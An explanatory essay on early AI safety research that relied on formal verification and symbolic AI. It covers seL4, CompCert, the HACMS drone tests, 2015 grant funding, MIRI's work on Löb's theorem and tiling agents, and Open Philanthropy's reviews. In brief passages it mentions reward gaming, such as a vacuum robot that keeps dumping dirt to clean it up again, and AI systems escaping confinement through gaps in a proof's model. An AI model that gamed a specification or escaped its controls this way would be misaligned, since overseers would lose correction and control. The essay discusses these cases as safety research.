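# What became of early AI safety research bets on formal methods and symbolic systems

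## What did it mean to make AI safe by proof, and why did it look reasonable in 2014?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a computer system must do and proving that it does so. Computer scientists have published correctness proofs for programs since at least the 1960s. Between about 2014 and 2019, some researchers in AI safety, a young field that tries to prevent harm from very capable AI, proposed applying these techniques to AI itself. They wanted to build advanced AI out of parts whose behaviour people could prove, or at least surround it with such parts. Some of the proposals depended on AI that reasons with explicit facts and rules. Nearly all of today's leading systems instead come from deep learning, which produces huge collections of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Researchers have since dropped some of the early proposals, neighbouring fields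 have taken over others, and a few have come back in a new form.

### A proof in miniature

A simple example is a program that takes two whole numbers, x and y, and returns the larger one, called m. It returns x if x ≥ y and y otherwise.

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For this program it needs two clauses:

- m ≥ x and m ≥ y
- m = x or m = y

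The proof follows the two branches of the code. If x ≥ y, the program returns x, which is at least as large as both inputs and equals one of them. If x < y, the program returns y, and the same reasoning applies with x and y swapped. Every pair of numbers falls under one of these cases, so the program meets its specification for all of them. Testing could not establish this even for a program this simple. Two 64-bit numbers form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years.

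If the engineer forgets the second clause, a program that returns |x| + |y| meets the remaining requirement, because that sum is never smaller than x or y. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8. The proof that the program meets its specification is correct, but the engineer wrote the wrong specification. If the engineer forgets the first clause instead, a program that always returns x passes. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics*, course notes for a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the same pair of clauses, with the inequalities reversed, for the smaller of two numbers.

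Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking the steps, that a system satisfies its specification. For large systems, people write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean whose small kernel checks each inference. As long as the kernel is correct, much of the software around it can have bugs without letting a false proof through.

Even a perfect proof applies to the real machine only if the other things it relies on, called the trusted base, are correct. For the little program, these include the proof checker, the compiler that translates the code for the processor, and the processor. They also include the assumption that the machine's numbers behave like the numbers in the proof. That assumption can fail for the sum |x| + |y|, because on a 64-bit machine adding two large values can overflow and produce a negative result, which violates even the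 weak specification.

### Symbolic AI and deep learning in 2014

Symbolic AI applies logical inference to explicit facts and rules. A symbolic medical program might contain the rule that a fever together with a stiff neck calls for a meningitis test. A doctor can read that rule and dispute it, and a proof can refer to it. Deep learning trains a many-layered neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its error on examples. The trained network may recognise meningitis better than the rules do, but it doesn't contain an explicit rule about stiff necks.

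By 2014 deep learning was clearly ahead in perception. A neural network had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and speech recognition was also shifting to neural networks. Symbolic methods were still widely used for planning, scheduling and theorem proving. Neither approach had produced anything close to a general-purpose system, and it was unclear how such a system would work internally.

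*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, made an influential guess about how AI systems would be built. It was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute went on to fund research of this kind. The paper acknowledged that statistical learning had brought the recent successes, but it described an AI agent as an assembly of distinct modules: a predictive model, an estimate of the current state, a utility function that scores outcomes, a policy that picks actions, and learning elements. If engineers could prove something about each module, they could combine the guarantees according to how the modules connect. The plan made sense for a machine built this way, though Russell and colleagues conceded that the field still lacked the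 formal "algebra" for comparing such designs.

### What formal methods had delivered

Their leading example was seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C code. The proof covers 7,500 of those lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel; the rest is start-up code.

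The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defined the effect of every operation, a more detailed executable version fixed the data structures, and the C code implemented the kernel. They proved in Isabelle that each level refines the one above it, which means every step the lower level can take corresponds to a step the upper level permits. The C code therefore never does anything outside the abstract specification. Most of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, statements about the kernel's data that must hold before and after each operation.

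All this took 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years, 11 of them on the kernel and 9 on tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Ordinary use by students and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. Verification exposed another 144, many of them typing errors that could crash the machine. Adding one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code took about a person-year of new proof, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to verify software that developers revise every week.

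The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, though defects have turned up in the start-up code, in assumptions about hardware and in unverified configurations. The team also extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer had to trust the compiler (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*).

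Other projects attacked the compiler directly. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into instructions for a processor common in aircraft. The central theorem has the form

Comp(S) = C and S ⇓ B, with B not an error, together imply C ⇓ B

where S is the source program, C the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means that S runs with observable behaviour B. In words: if the compiler produces output and the source program runs without error, the compiled program behaves identically. The code and proof came to 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years. Leroy pointed out that a compiler which rejects every program would satisfy the theorem too, a grown-up relative of the program that returns 8.

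CompCert also uses a technique that matters for AI. Assigning a program's variables to the processor's few registers is a hard search problem, and the usual heuristic is difficult to prove correct. Leroy left the heuristic unproved and used a small verified checker to accept or reject each assignment it produces, so a bug in the heuristic can stop the compilation but cannot corrupt the result.

An independent group later tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts that CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. The testers used about six years of processor time looking for errors in the proved middle section and found none of the kind they had found in every other compiler.

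Because of the kernel and the compiler, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which Fisher and colleagues helped to run. Its goal was to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. A Red Team of professional attackers first had six weeks with full access to the source code of an ordinary quadcopter and several other vehicles. They broke into all of them and took control of the quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rebuilt the software and proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would discard any message without valid credentials. The Red Team tried for another six weeks to get in and failed.

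In the next phase, the attackers received administrator rights on one part of the quadcopter's mission computer, where ordinary Linux software ran a camera. The seL4 kernel isolated that part from the rest. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not affect the flying. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, went through the same kind of testing. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes the final test in February 2017, when rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer in flight. The article reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew on safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

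That flight came too late to persuade anyone in 2014, and HACMS was still running when Russell and colleagues cited it. The flight's significance is also easy to overstate. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) disclosed that the helicopter's flight-control computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. The team had also assumed from the start that an authorised user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft. The proofs covered who could send commands and which parts of memory a program could reach. Nobody proved that the camera software recognised anything correctly, which is the harder half of the job for AI safety. DARPA has since announced that the US Air Force will use the security methods in its MQ-9 Reaper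 drone programme.

### The argument for the bet

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the boldest case for proof. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) argued that if future AI could do great harm, its builders need very good grounds for believing it is safe. An AI that had learned human morality by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) might be perfectly safe, but it is hard to see what would convince anyone to release it. Builders therefore need a convincing argument, and a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. Omohundro called this "the only path that appears to be open to us".

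The practical plan was a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Developers would begin with tightly confined systems whose safety properties are easy to write down: they run only on specified hardware, stay within their allotted resources, do not replicate, and do not self-improve in uncontrolled ways. Developers would prove those properties, then use the confined systems to help build and verify more capable ones. Omohundro left the properties of systems that act freely in the world for later.

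The reasoning is weakest where it moves from "rigorously correct argument" to "proof". Any argument that a machine is safe in the world contains claims about the world, and mathematics cannot establish those. HACMS engineers faced this problem even with a helicopter. Alongside their theorem-proving tools, they built one that organises ordinary evidence into a structured case, for properties that Cofer and colleagues said were harder to formalise.

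Still, the complaint about testing was sound. Fisher and colleagues quote engineers at Amazon's cloud business who turned to formal methods because their code could reach an astronomical number of states and tests kept missing subtle design errors. Advanced AI makes the problem worse, because testers try only the situations they think of, and a system more capable than they are may get into others. Neither Omohundro nor Russell and colleagues put the point quite this way, but it is probably the best reason for wanting a proof. The seL4 kernel shows why. Klein and colleagues assumed that programs running on it could do anything with the memory open to them, so the theorem holds however clever or malicious a program is. To get out, a program would have to exploit something the model omits. For example, the proofs of confidentiality do not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

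Russell and colleagues were more careful about what a proof would buy. They separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and listed security and human control as further problems. A verification theorem about an agent, they wrote, has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

A verified agent can still go wrong if the assumption φ is false in the real world, or if the requirement ψ is satisfied but isn't what anyone wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. A careful reader can see that a specification for finding the larger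 of two numbers is complete. But there is no second formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against, and they accepted that nobody can straightforwardly prove that satisfying ψ leads to a beneficial agent. The difficulty of writing ψ was later a major reason researchers left the approach.

Learning added a difficulty of its own, because the designer no longer writes the behaviour that needs a proof. Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees, of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". In the simplest textbook case, a learner that fits all its training data and chooses among N possible rules needs

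(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

independent examples to earn such a guarantee. A small network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. For an error rate of 1% the formula then gives more than two billion examples, and the guarantee extends only to new cases from the same source as the training data. Russell and colleagues called the necessary samples prohibitively large and the usual assumptions somewhat unrealistic. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document, even allowed that standards and methods from software engineering might prove a better route to confidence in large AI systems than formal verification.

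So the case in 2014 and 2015 was respectable and incomplete. Engineers had shown that they could prove deep properties of real software about ten thousand lines long, at a high price, when the specification was clear. Whether anything similar could work for an AI system depended on how people would build it, and researchers placed five rather different bets:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, studied idealised agents that act only on what they can prove, and asked how such an agent could trust a successor that relies on the same proof system.
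- Engineers of safety-critical systems hoped to put verified software around a learning system, so that a checked component could block a dangerous action whatever the learner proposed.
- Specialists in automated reasoning tried to verify the trained neural network itself, by proving that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set.
- Researchers in machine ethics wanted to write moral rules in a logical language that a machine could apply and a person could inspect.
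- A few people proposed to replace gradient descent altogether with some way of building AI whose products humans could understand and prove things about, an idea absent from the priorities paper.

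## Who backed these ideas between 2014 and 2019, and with how much money?

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work that applied proof to advanced AI, and the sums were small. The clearest record of what they chose to fund is the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, the first peer-reviewed one in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, helped fund that competition and later became a major supporter of MIRI. Public agencies spent far more on formal methods, but mostly for other purposes.

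### The 2015 grant programme

After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million of it in a first round. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). *AI risk*, a set of slides by institute co-founder Victoria Krakovna, puts the requests at about $100 million. Thirty-seven teams won funding, roughly one applicant in eight.

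The Future of Life Institute has published several totals for the awards in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, including $6.5 million on the program's page and $7.1 million in the annual report. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, and the shares below are based on that sum.

The call for proposals listed verification first among its computer-science topics. The open letter that accompanied the priorities paper by Russell and colleagues also named formal methods as one of the fields the work would need, along with economics, law, philosophy and computer security. Its signatories included Omohundro, several MIRI researchers, and three leading figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

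The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* has a summary of every winning project, which makes it possible to sort them. Each grant counts once, according to what its summary or abstract makes central:

- **Proof or verification:** the main product is a machine-checked proof, or software for making such proofs.
- **Symbolic reasoning or explicit ethics:** the main product is a set of rules, constraints or moral criteria for a machine to apply.
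- **Statistical learning or inference:** the project builds or studies systems that draw conclusions from data.
- **Other technical work:** the project designs or analyses AI systems, but none of the three methods above dominates.
- **Policy, forecasting or outreach:** the main product is advice, prediction, regulation, a code of conduct for people, or training and meetings.

| Centre of the project | Lead investigators | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
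|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or verification | Aiken, Kumar, Platzer | 3 | $337,563 | 5.0% |
| Symbolic reasoning or explicit ethics | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld | 3 | $675,000 | 10.1% |
| Statistical learning or inference | Christiano, Dietterich, Ermon, Evans, Herd, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Rubinstein, Russell, Sotala, Ziebart | 12 | $1,897,670 | 28.3% |
| Other technical work | Fallenstein, Parkes, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller | 5 | $896,650 | 13.4% |
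| Policy, forecasting or outreach | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Roff, Salamon, Selman, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge | 14 | $2,897,947 | 43.2% |

Proof-based work was therefore a small but visible part of the portfolio. A single award of $1.5 million, for Nick Bostrom's policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, inflates the last row, but the three proof projects received only 9% of the money even among the 23 technical grants. If a person-year of research cost $150,000, those three grants together would have paid for a little over two person-years, compared with the roughly 20 that the seL4 proof had taken.

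The largest of the three grants, $200,000, went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University. Platzer had built KeYmaera, a theorem prover for machines in which software controls physical motion, and had used it to analyse ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. That analysis took considerable effort, and the grant was meant to make such work easier for other systems that contain AI. A later Future of Life Institute account of the project describes work on explicit proof certificates, which record why engineers believe a system is safe.

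Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 to write programs that update beliefs from evidence and to prove that these programs obey the laws of probability. The plan covered four standard inference algorithms, each of which needed its own definition of correctness and branch of formalised mathematics. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to implement toy agents that use proofs to reason about modifying themselves.

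Several of the classifications are debatable. Aiken promised a proof, but about statistical programs. Moving that grant to the statistical row would leave two proof projects with 3.5% of the money. Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, promised probabilistic reasoning with "certificates" of accuracy, like those in formal verification. That project is in the statistical row because the certificates would bound the error of an estimate, and Open Philanthropy cited it as an example of work on calibrating uncertainty. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed mathematical foundations for well-behaved agents, but the abstract lists toy models and definitions as the planned results, not verified systems. Adding the Ermon and Fallenstein grants to the original three would give five proof grants with 12.5% of the money.

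The symbolic row also includes projects that are hard to classify. Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padova, planned to express ethical principles as logical constraints ranked by priority, and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington wanted planning software to respect stated social norms. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University wanted to build rights, roles and promises into a machine's decisions, but it also planned to use machine learning to find out which factors people care about. Long Ouyang's project is hard to place because it would have produced readable programs by statistically inferring what the user meant.

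One winner, Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, criticised the proof approach. Steunebrink wrote that people who wanted to verify self-improving systems tended to look to formal proof first. But proofs depend on idealised assumptions about the world, Steunebrink argued, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, causes proof-based systems to lose trust in their successors. Finding a provably beneficial self-modification would also take tremendous foresight or an intractable search. Steunebrink proposed a machine that makes small, reversible changes to itself and keeps those that experience supports. The reviewers gave this project $196,650, more than Aiken and Kumar received between them.

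Deep learning received even less money than proof. Only two projects focused on it: Fuxin Li's study of when a deep network will be wrong, and Kaj Sotala's attempt to have networks learn moral concepts as humans do. Together they received $141,642. Adding Seth Herd's neural-network model of motivation in the brain raises the total to $240,042, still less than the proof projects received. The reviewers spread small sums widely, and most of the statistical projects concerned learning systems in general, so the field neither concentrated its money on theorem proving nor ignored neural networks.

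### Why the portfolio is an imperfect measure

The awards reflect more than the funders' preferences. Open Philanthropy explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. It thought it was too early to have confident expectations about research directions, and it wanted a range of approaches. Its own tentative favourites, which did not include verification, were transparency, robustness to unfamiliar situations, calibrated uncertainty and forecasting.

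The competition let universities charge at most 15% for overheads, and its organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure contributed to this and might partly explain the shortage of deep-learning projects, but it had not been able to ask the applicants. The rejected proposals remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether few verification researchers applied or many applied and lost.

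Verification researchers could also seek money elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute wanted work that was too long-term or too speculative for conventional funders, and told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for DARPA or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research in computing. A specialist in verified compilers or flight software could apply to a public agency instead, and DARPA had already paid for the hardened quadcopter and helicopter. Such public programmes were much larger than anything the philanthropists offered, but they mostly aimed to protect conventional software. The small share of the 2015 awards that went to proof work is therefore weak evidence about the health of formal methods as a discipline, though it does indicate how little money went to proving things about advanced AI.

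### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

MIRI received more than any of the verification projects. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, nearly five times what the three proof grants provided over their whole duration. In 2016 it received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date, and $300,000 from a private donor, Blake Borgeson.

The grant came with an unusually blunt assessment. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent the papers to its own technical advisers and eight outside academics. Four of the results MIRI chose concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Only the fifth, by Fallenstein and Kumar, involved a proof assistant. It was about getting the proof assistant HOL to reason about its own logic.

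The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore declined to give about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave the smaller sum, partly because it doubted its ability to judge such unusual work and partly because it valued having people in the field who thought differently. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress.

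The proof paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer considered it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find even one reviewer with the right background. But the praise was for the difficulty of the work, so it didn't resolve the advisers' doubts about the relevance of MIRI's agenda.

Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* announced another $2,652,500 over two years. Together with the earlier grant, these come to $6.9 million, slightly more than all 37 awards from the 2015 competition combined. At most this much went to MIRI's agent foundations work, its mathematical research on idealised reasoning, because MIRI had opened a second line of research, on machine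 learning, in May 2016, and the 2017 grant was for general support.

### Eight people in a workshop

The Future of Life Institute's programme also helped pay for meetings. On 1–3 April 2016 MIRI held a workshop called "Self-Reference, Type Theory, and Formal Verification". Type theory is the family of logics behind proof assistants such as Coq and Lean, in which a statement corresponds to a type and a proof of it to a program of that type. The participants wanted to study systems that model themselves, and a proof assistant that can reason about its own logic is a simple example. According to Kumar's grant abstract, researchers had worked out partial solutions to the problems of self-reference with pen and paper, but existing software gave too little support to implement and study them easily.

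Eight people took part, according to the Future of Life Institute:

- Benya (also Benja) Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI
- Daniel Selsam and Nathaniel Thomas of Stanford
- Jason Gross of MIT
- Ramana Kumar of Cambridge
- Jack Gallagher of Gallabytes
- Miëtek Bak of Least Fixed

A MIRI workshop on transparency in late May drew 20 people, including researchers from Google, IBM and several universities. It was part of a 22-day summer series that had more than 50 participants from 25 institutions. LaVictoire, Thomas and Gallagher attended both workshops.

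Kumar continued to work in both fields. Cutler (2017) reported on Cambridge's website in July that Kumar had won a prize for the year's outstanding dissertation on programming languages. The dissertation, *Self-compilation and self-verification*, showed that end-to-end verification of software is possible and applied the idea to a compiler and a theorem prover. By then Kumar had moved to Australia to work at the University of New South Wales and Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. Fallenstein was still at MIRI, and the two continued to present the work on self-reference together. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) introduced it as a contribution to beneficial AI at a conference on AI and theorem proving in Obergurgl, Austria. Kumar's title slide listed the Australian employers beside a MIRI email address.

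## Can an agent that acts on proofs trust a successor that does the same?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed research problems for MIRI that they thought almost any very capable AI would face and ordinary AI research might never solve. They left out verifying existing programs because an active community was already working on it. One problem on the list was how an agent can reason reliably about another agent more intelligent than itself, which they called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor can't predict each of the successor's decisions, since it would have little use for a successor if it could. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds, and if it acts only on proofs, it must prove that those grounds hold.

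MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because an AI might rewrite itself many times. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), he argued that the total risk of catastrophe should not include an independent risk from each rewrite. If each of 1,000 rewrites had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. A proof adds no such risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true. He also expected the early rewrites to take place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the world outside it.

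### How Löb's theorem blocks the proof

Suppose an agent, A, has the goal G of keeping a reactor from overheating. A reasons in a theory T, a formal system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of a → G, the statement that if A takes this action, the reactor stays cool. A is considering whether to hand the controls to B, a successor with the same goal, theory and rule for acting, but with faster hardware that will let it find proofs A never found.

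Let □φ stand for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". To approve B, A would have to reason as follows:

1. B's source code lets B take an action b only if T proves b → G. T can therefore prove that if B takes b, then □(b → G).
2. A has to get from □(b → G) to b → G. In other words, A needs to know that what T proves about b is true.
3. A can't foresee which action B will choose, so T has to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action open to B.

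Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore prove the implication in step 3 only for statements that it already proves. If T proved the implication for every action, it would also prove that every action, even draining the coolant, keeps the reactor cool, and A's rule would permit anything. A theory that describes the reactor correctly doesn't prove this, so A cannot approve B even though B is exactly as careful as A, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

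The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It uses three properties of □, which hold for any sentences φ and χ:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Then:

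1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. The first two properties turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By the third property T proves □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. T proves □φ → φ by supposition, so T proves □ψ → φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. By the first property T proves □ψ, and with line 4 it proves φ.

Levine notes in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that if φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

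*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same difficulty extends beyond arithmetic to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which much of game theory, computer science and philosophy relies on. These logics usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that the agent doesn't believe contradictions. They become inconsistent if the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem by changing the rules for knowledge and belief.

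A could try to avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another agent like itself. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only delay this. Each generation can also trust less than its parent could, although successors were supposed to be more capable.

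### What the workarounds give up

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the obstacle in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling" agents. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles. The draft contained two constructions for an endless sequence of agents. In both, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next one, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level.

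One construction adds an exception to each agent's axioms. The agent in generation n assumes that whatever the next generation's theory proves is true, unless n encodes a proof that standard set theory is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that no such proof exists, in which case the exception never applies and the chain of approvals continues forever. But no agent in the chain can prove this, so each must allow that the chain might end at a later generation, and this keeps the theories consistent. The drawback is that an agent's confidence in its successor depends on a fact unrelated to the successor.

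The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses a countdown. All generations share a theory containing an unspecified number κ, which represents how many levels of trust remain. A successor must prove its results for whatever value κ has, and the agent that builds it interprets those results with κ reduced by one. Every generation can follow the same written rule, but the guarantee covers only a finite, unspecified number of further steps.

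Fallenstein and Soares developed the countdown into model polymorphism, which they presented at a conference in 2014 and discussed in a technical report on Vingean reflection, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explains the method with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. One safe policy is to require a proof that each update protects the file, and to forbid any change to the proof checker. Updates that may also change the proof checker are harder to handle.

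Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it receives a proof of the following statement for every t:

if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the usual axioms of set theory. Those axioms can't prove that such a size exists. If the verifier assumes one more inaccessible cardinal than the proof it is checking, it can show that the proof's conclusion is true. Each update uses up one level of trust but also leaves one fewer update remaining. These reductions cancel, so every later version can use the same installation rule.

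To cover every value of t, the verifier has to assume that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. Set theorists often study assumptions of this kind, and this one is less arbitrary than the exception about inconsistency proofs. The countdown also works only for goals whose violation would happen after some finite number of updates, such as "never overwrite this file." It doesn't work for "eventually deliver the medicine," because each version could leave the delivery to the next without breaking the rule at any particular step.

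*Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers a simpler approach, in which the successor may prove theorems but not act on them. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of its source code are off limits. A cautious engineer would probably do this, but it avoids the question of when to trust an independent successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that they had only partly solved the underlying puzzles and had no satisfactory decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities.

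### Building it in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented part of this theory in HOL4, a higher-order logic proof assistant that Kumar already knew well. Kumar and collaborators had earlier defined inside HOL what it means for HOL to prove something (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). There are therefore two copies of the logic, an "outer" HOL that is the working proof assistant and an "inner" HOL that is a mathematical object the outer one describes.

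An earlier soundness theorem showed that if inner HOL proves a sentence, the sentence is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that satisfies the axioms. But in some of these models, the inner symbol for "number" refers to something other than numbers. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a model in which every relevant inner symbol means the same as its outer counterpart. For any given sentence, it also produces a machine-checked certificate that the two meanings match. Together, the soundness theorem and the certificate yield the principle the agents need: if inner HOL proves φ, then φ. The large-cardinal assumption in the outer logic keeps this consistent with Löb's theorem. The work took about 1,800 lines of program code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

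They also implemented model polymorphism, but not the operating system or any other program that replaces itself. The outside Open Philanthropy reviewer who admired the paper pointed this out, and added that the software seemed to lack a working checker for inner proofs, which a self-updating program would need. MIRI's director agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016).

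Kumar had a grant from the Future of Life Institute to run the missing experiment. By September 2016, Soares reported, progress was slow because of "rough edges" in the HOL proof assistant, which needed further development before reflection would work properly. Kumar, one of HOL's main contributors, was well placed to do this. MIRI also had an intern trying something similar in another kind of proof assistant, and it was advertising for a full-time researcher. The *hol-reflection* code repository credits the grant, and its instructions require the user to install CakeML, the verified compiler project to which Kumar contributed.

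The project was supposed to reveal gaps in the theory and encourage the verification community to build tools for systems that change over time, which MIRI doubted the community would do unprompted. Soares stressed that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers.

One working system, a theorem prover called Milawa, could already replace its own proof checker. Before installing a new checker, Milawa requires a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because Milawa doesn't have to prove that its own theorems are true. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to relax this restriction and accept any new checker with a proof of soundness. Milawa's rule may be enough for an AI that only needs to reason faster.

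### Would a real agent have this problem?

Most objections to the HOL paper concerned its relevance. One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that would use logic where it helped but not decide what to do by proving theorems. Another thought an agent could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use to judge their own, and that the obstacle would probably not arise for an agent reasoning this way with probabilities. Recent progress in AI also made this adviser doubt that anyone would understand the reasoning of practical systems well enough to prove strong claims about it.

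Soares agreed with much of this, writing that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based" and that people manage to trust themselves most of the time without a proof. Soares said MIRI used logic because it was the best mathematical tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Any reasoner that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows has to deal with such claims, and logic was the simplest setting for studying the problem. Soares also argued that a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably fail too, and that researchers should find out which kinds of self-reference are safe because self-reference can cause trouble outside formal logic.

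Yudkowsky had made a similar argument with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build a chess computer, but someone who can't describe even the unlimited player doesn't yet understand the game. The comparison depends on the unlimited version being a simplified form of the real problem. In chess it clearly is, because the unlimited player and a real chess computer follow the same rules, but nobody knew whether the same was true of AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement argued that there were so many possible models of self-improving AI that work on any one of them had a tiny chance of mattering. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that people would learn more from a precise failure than from a vague worry.

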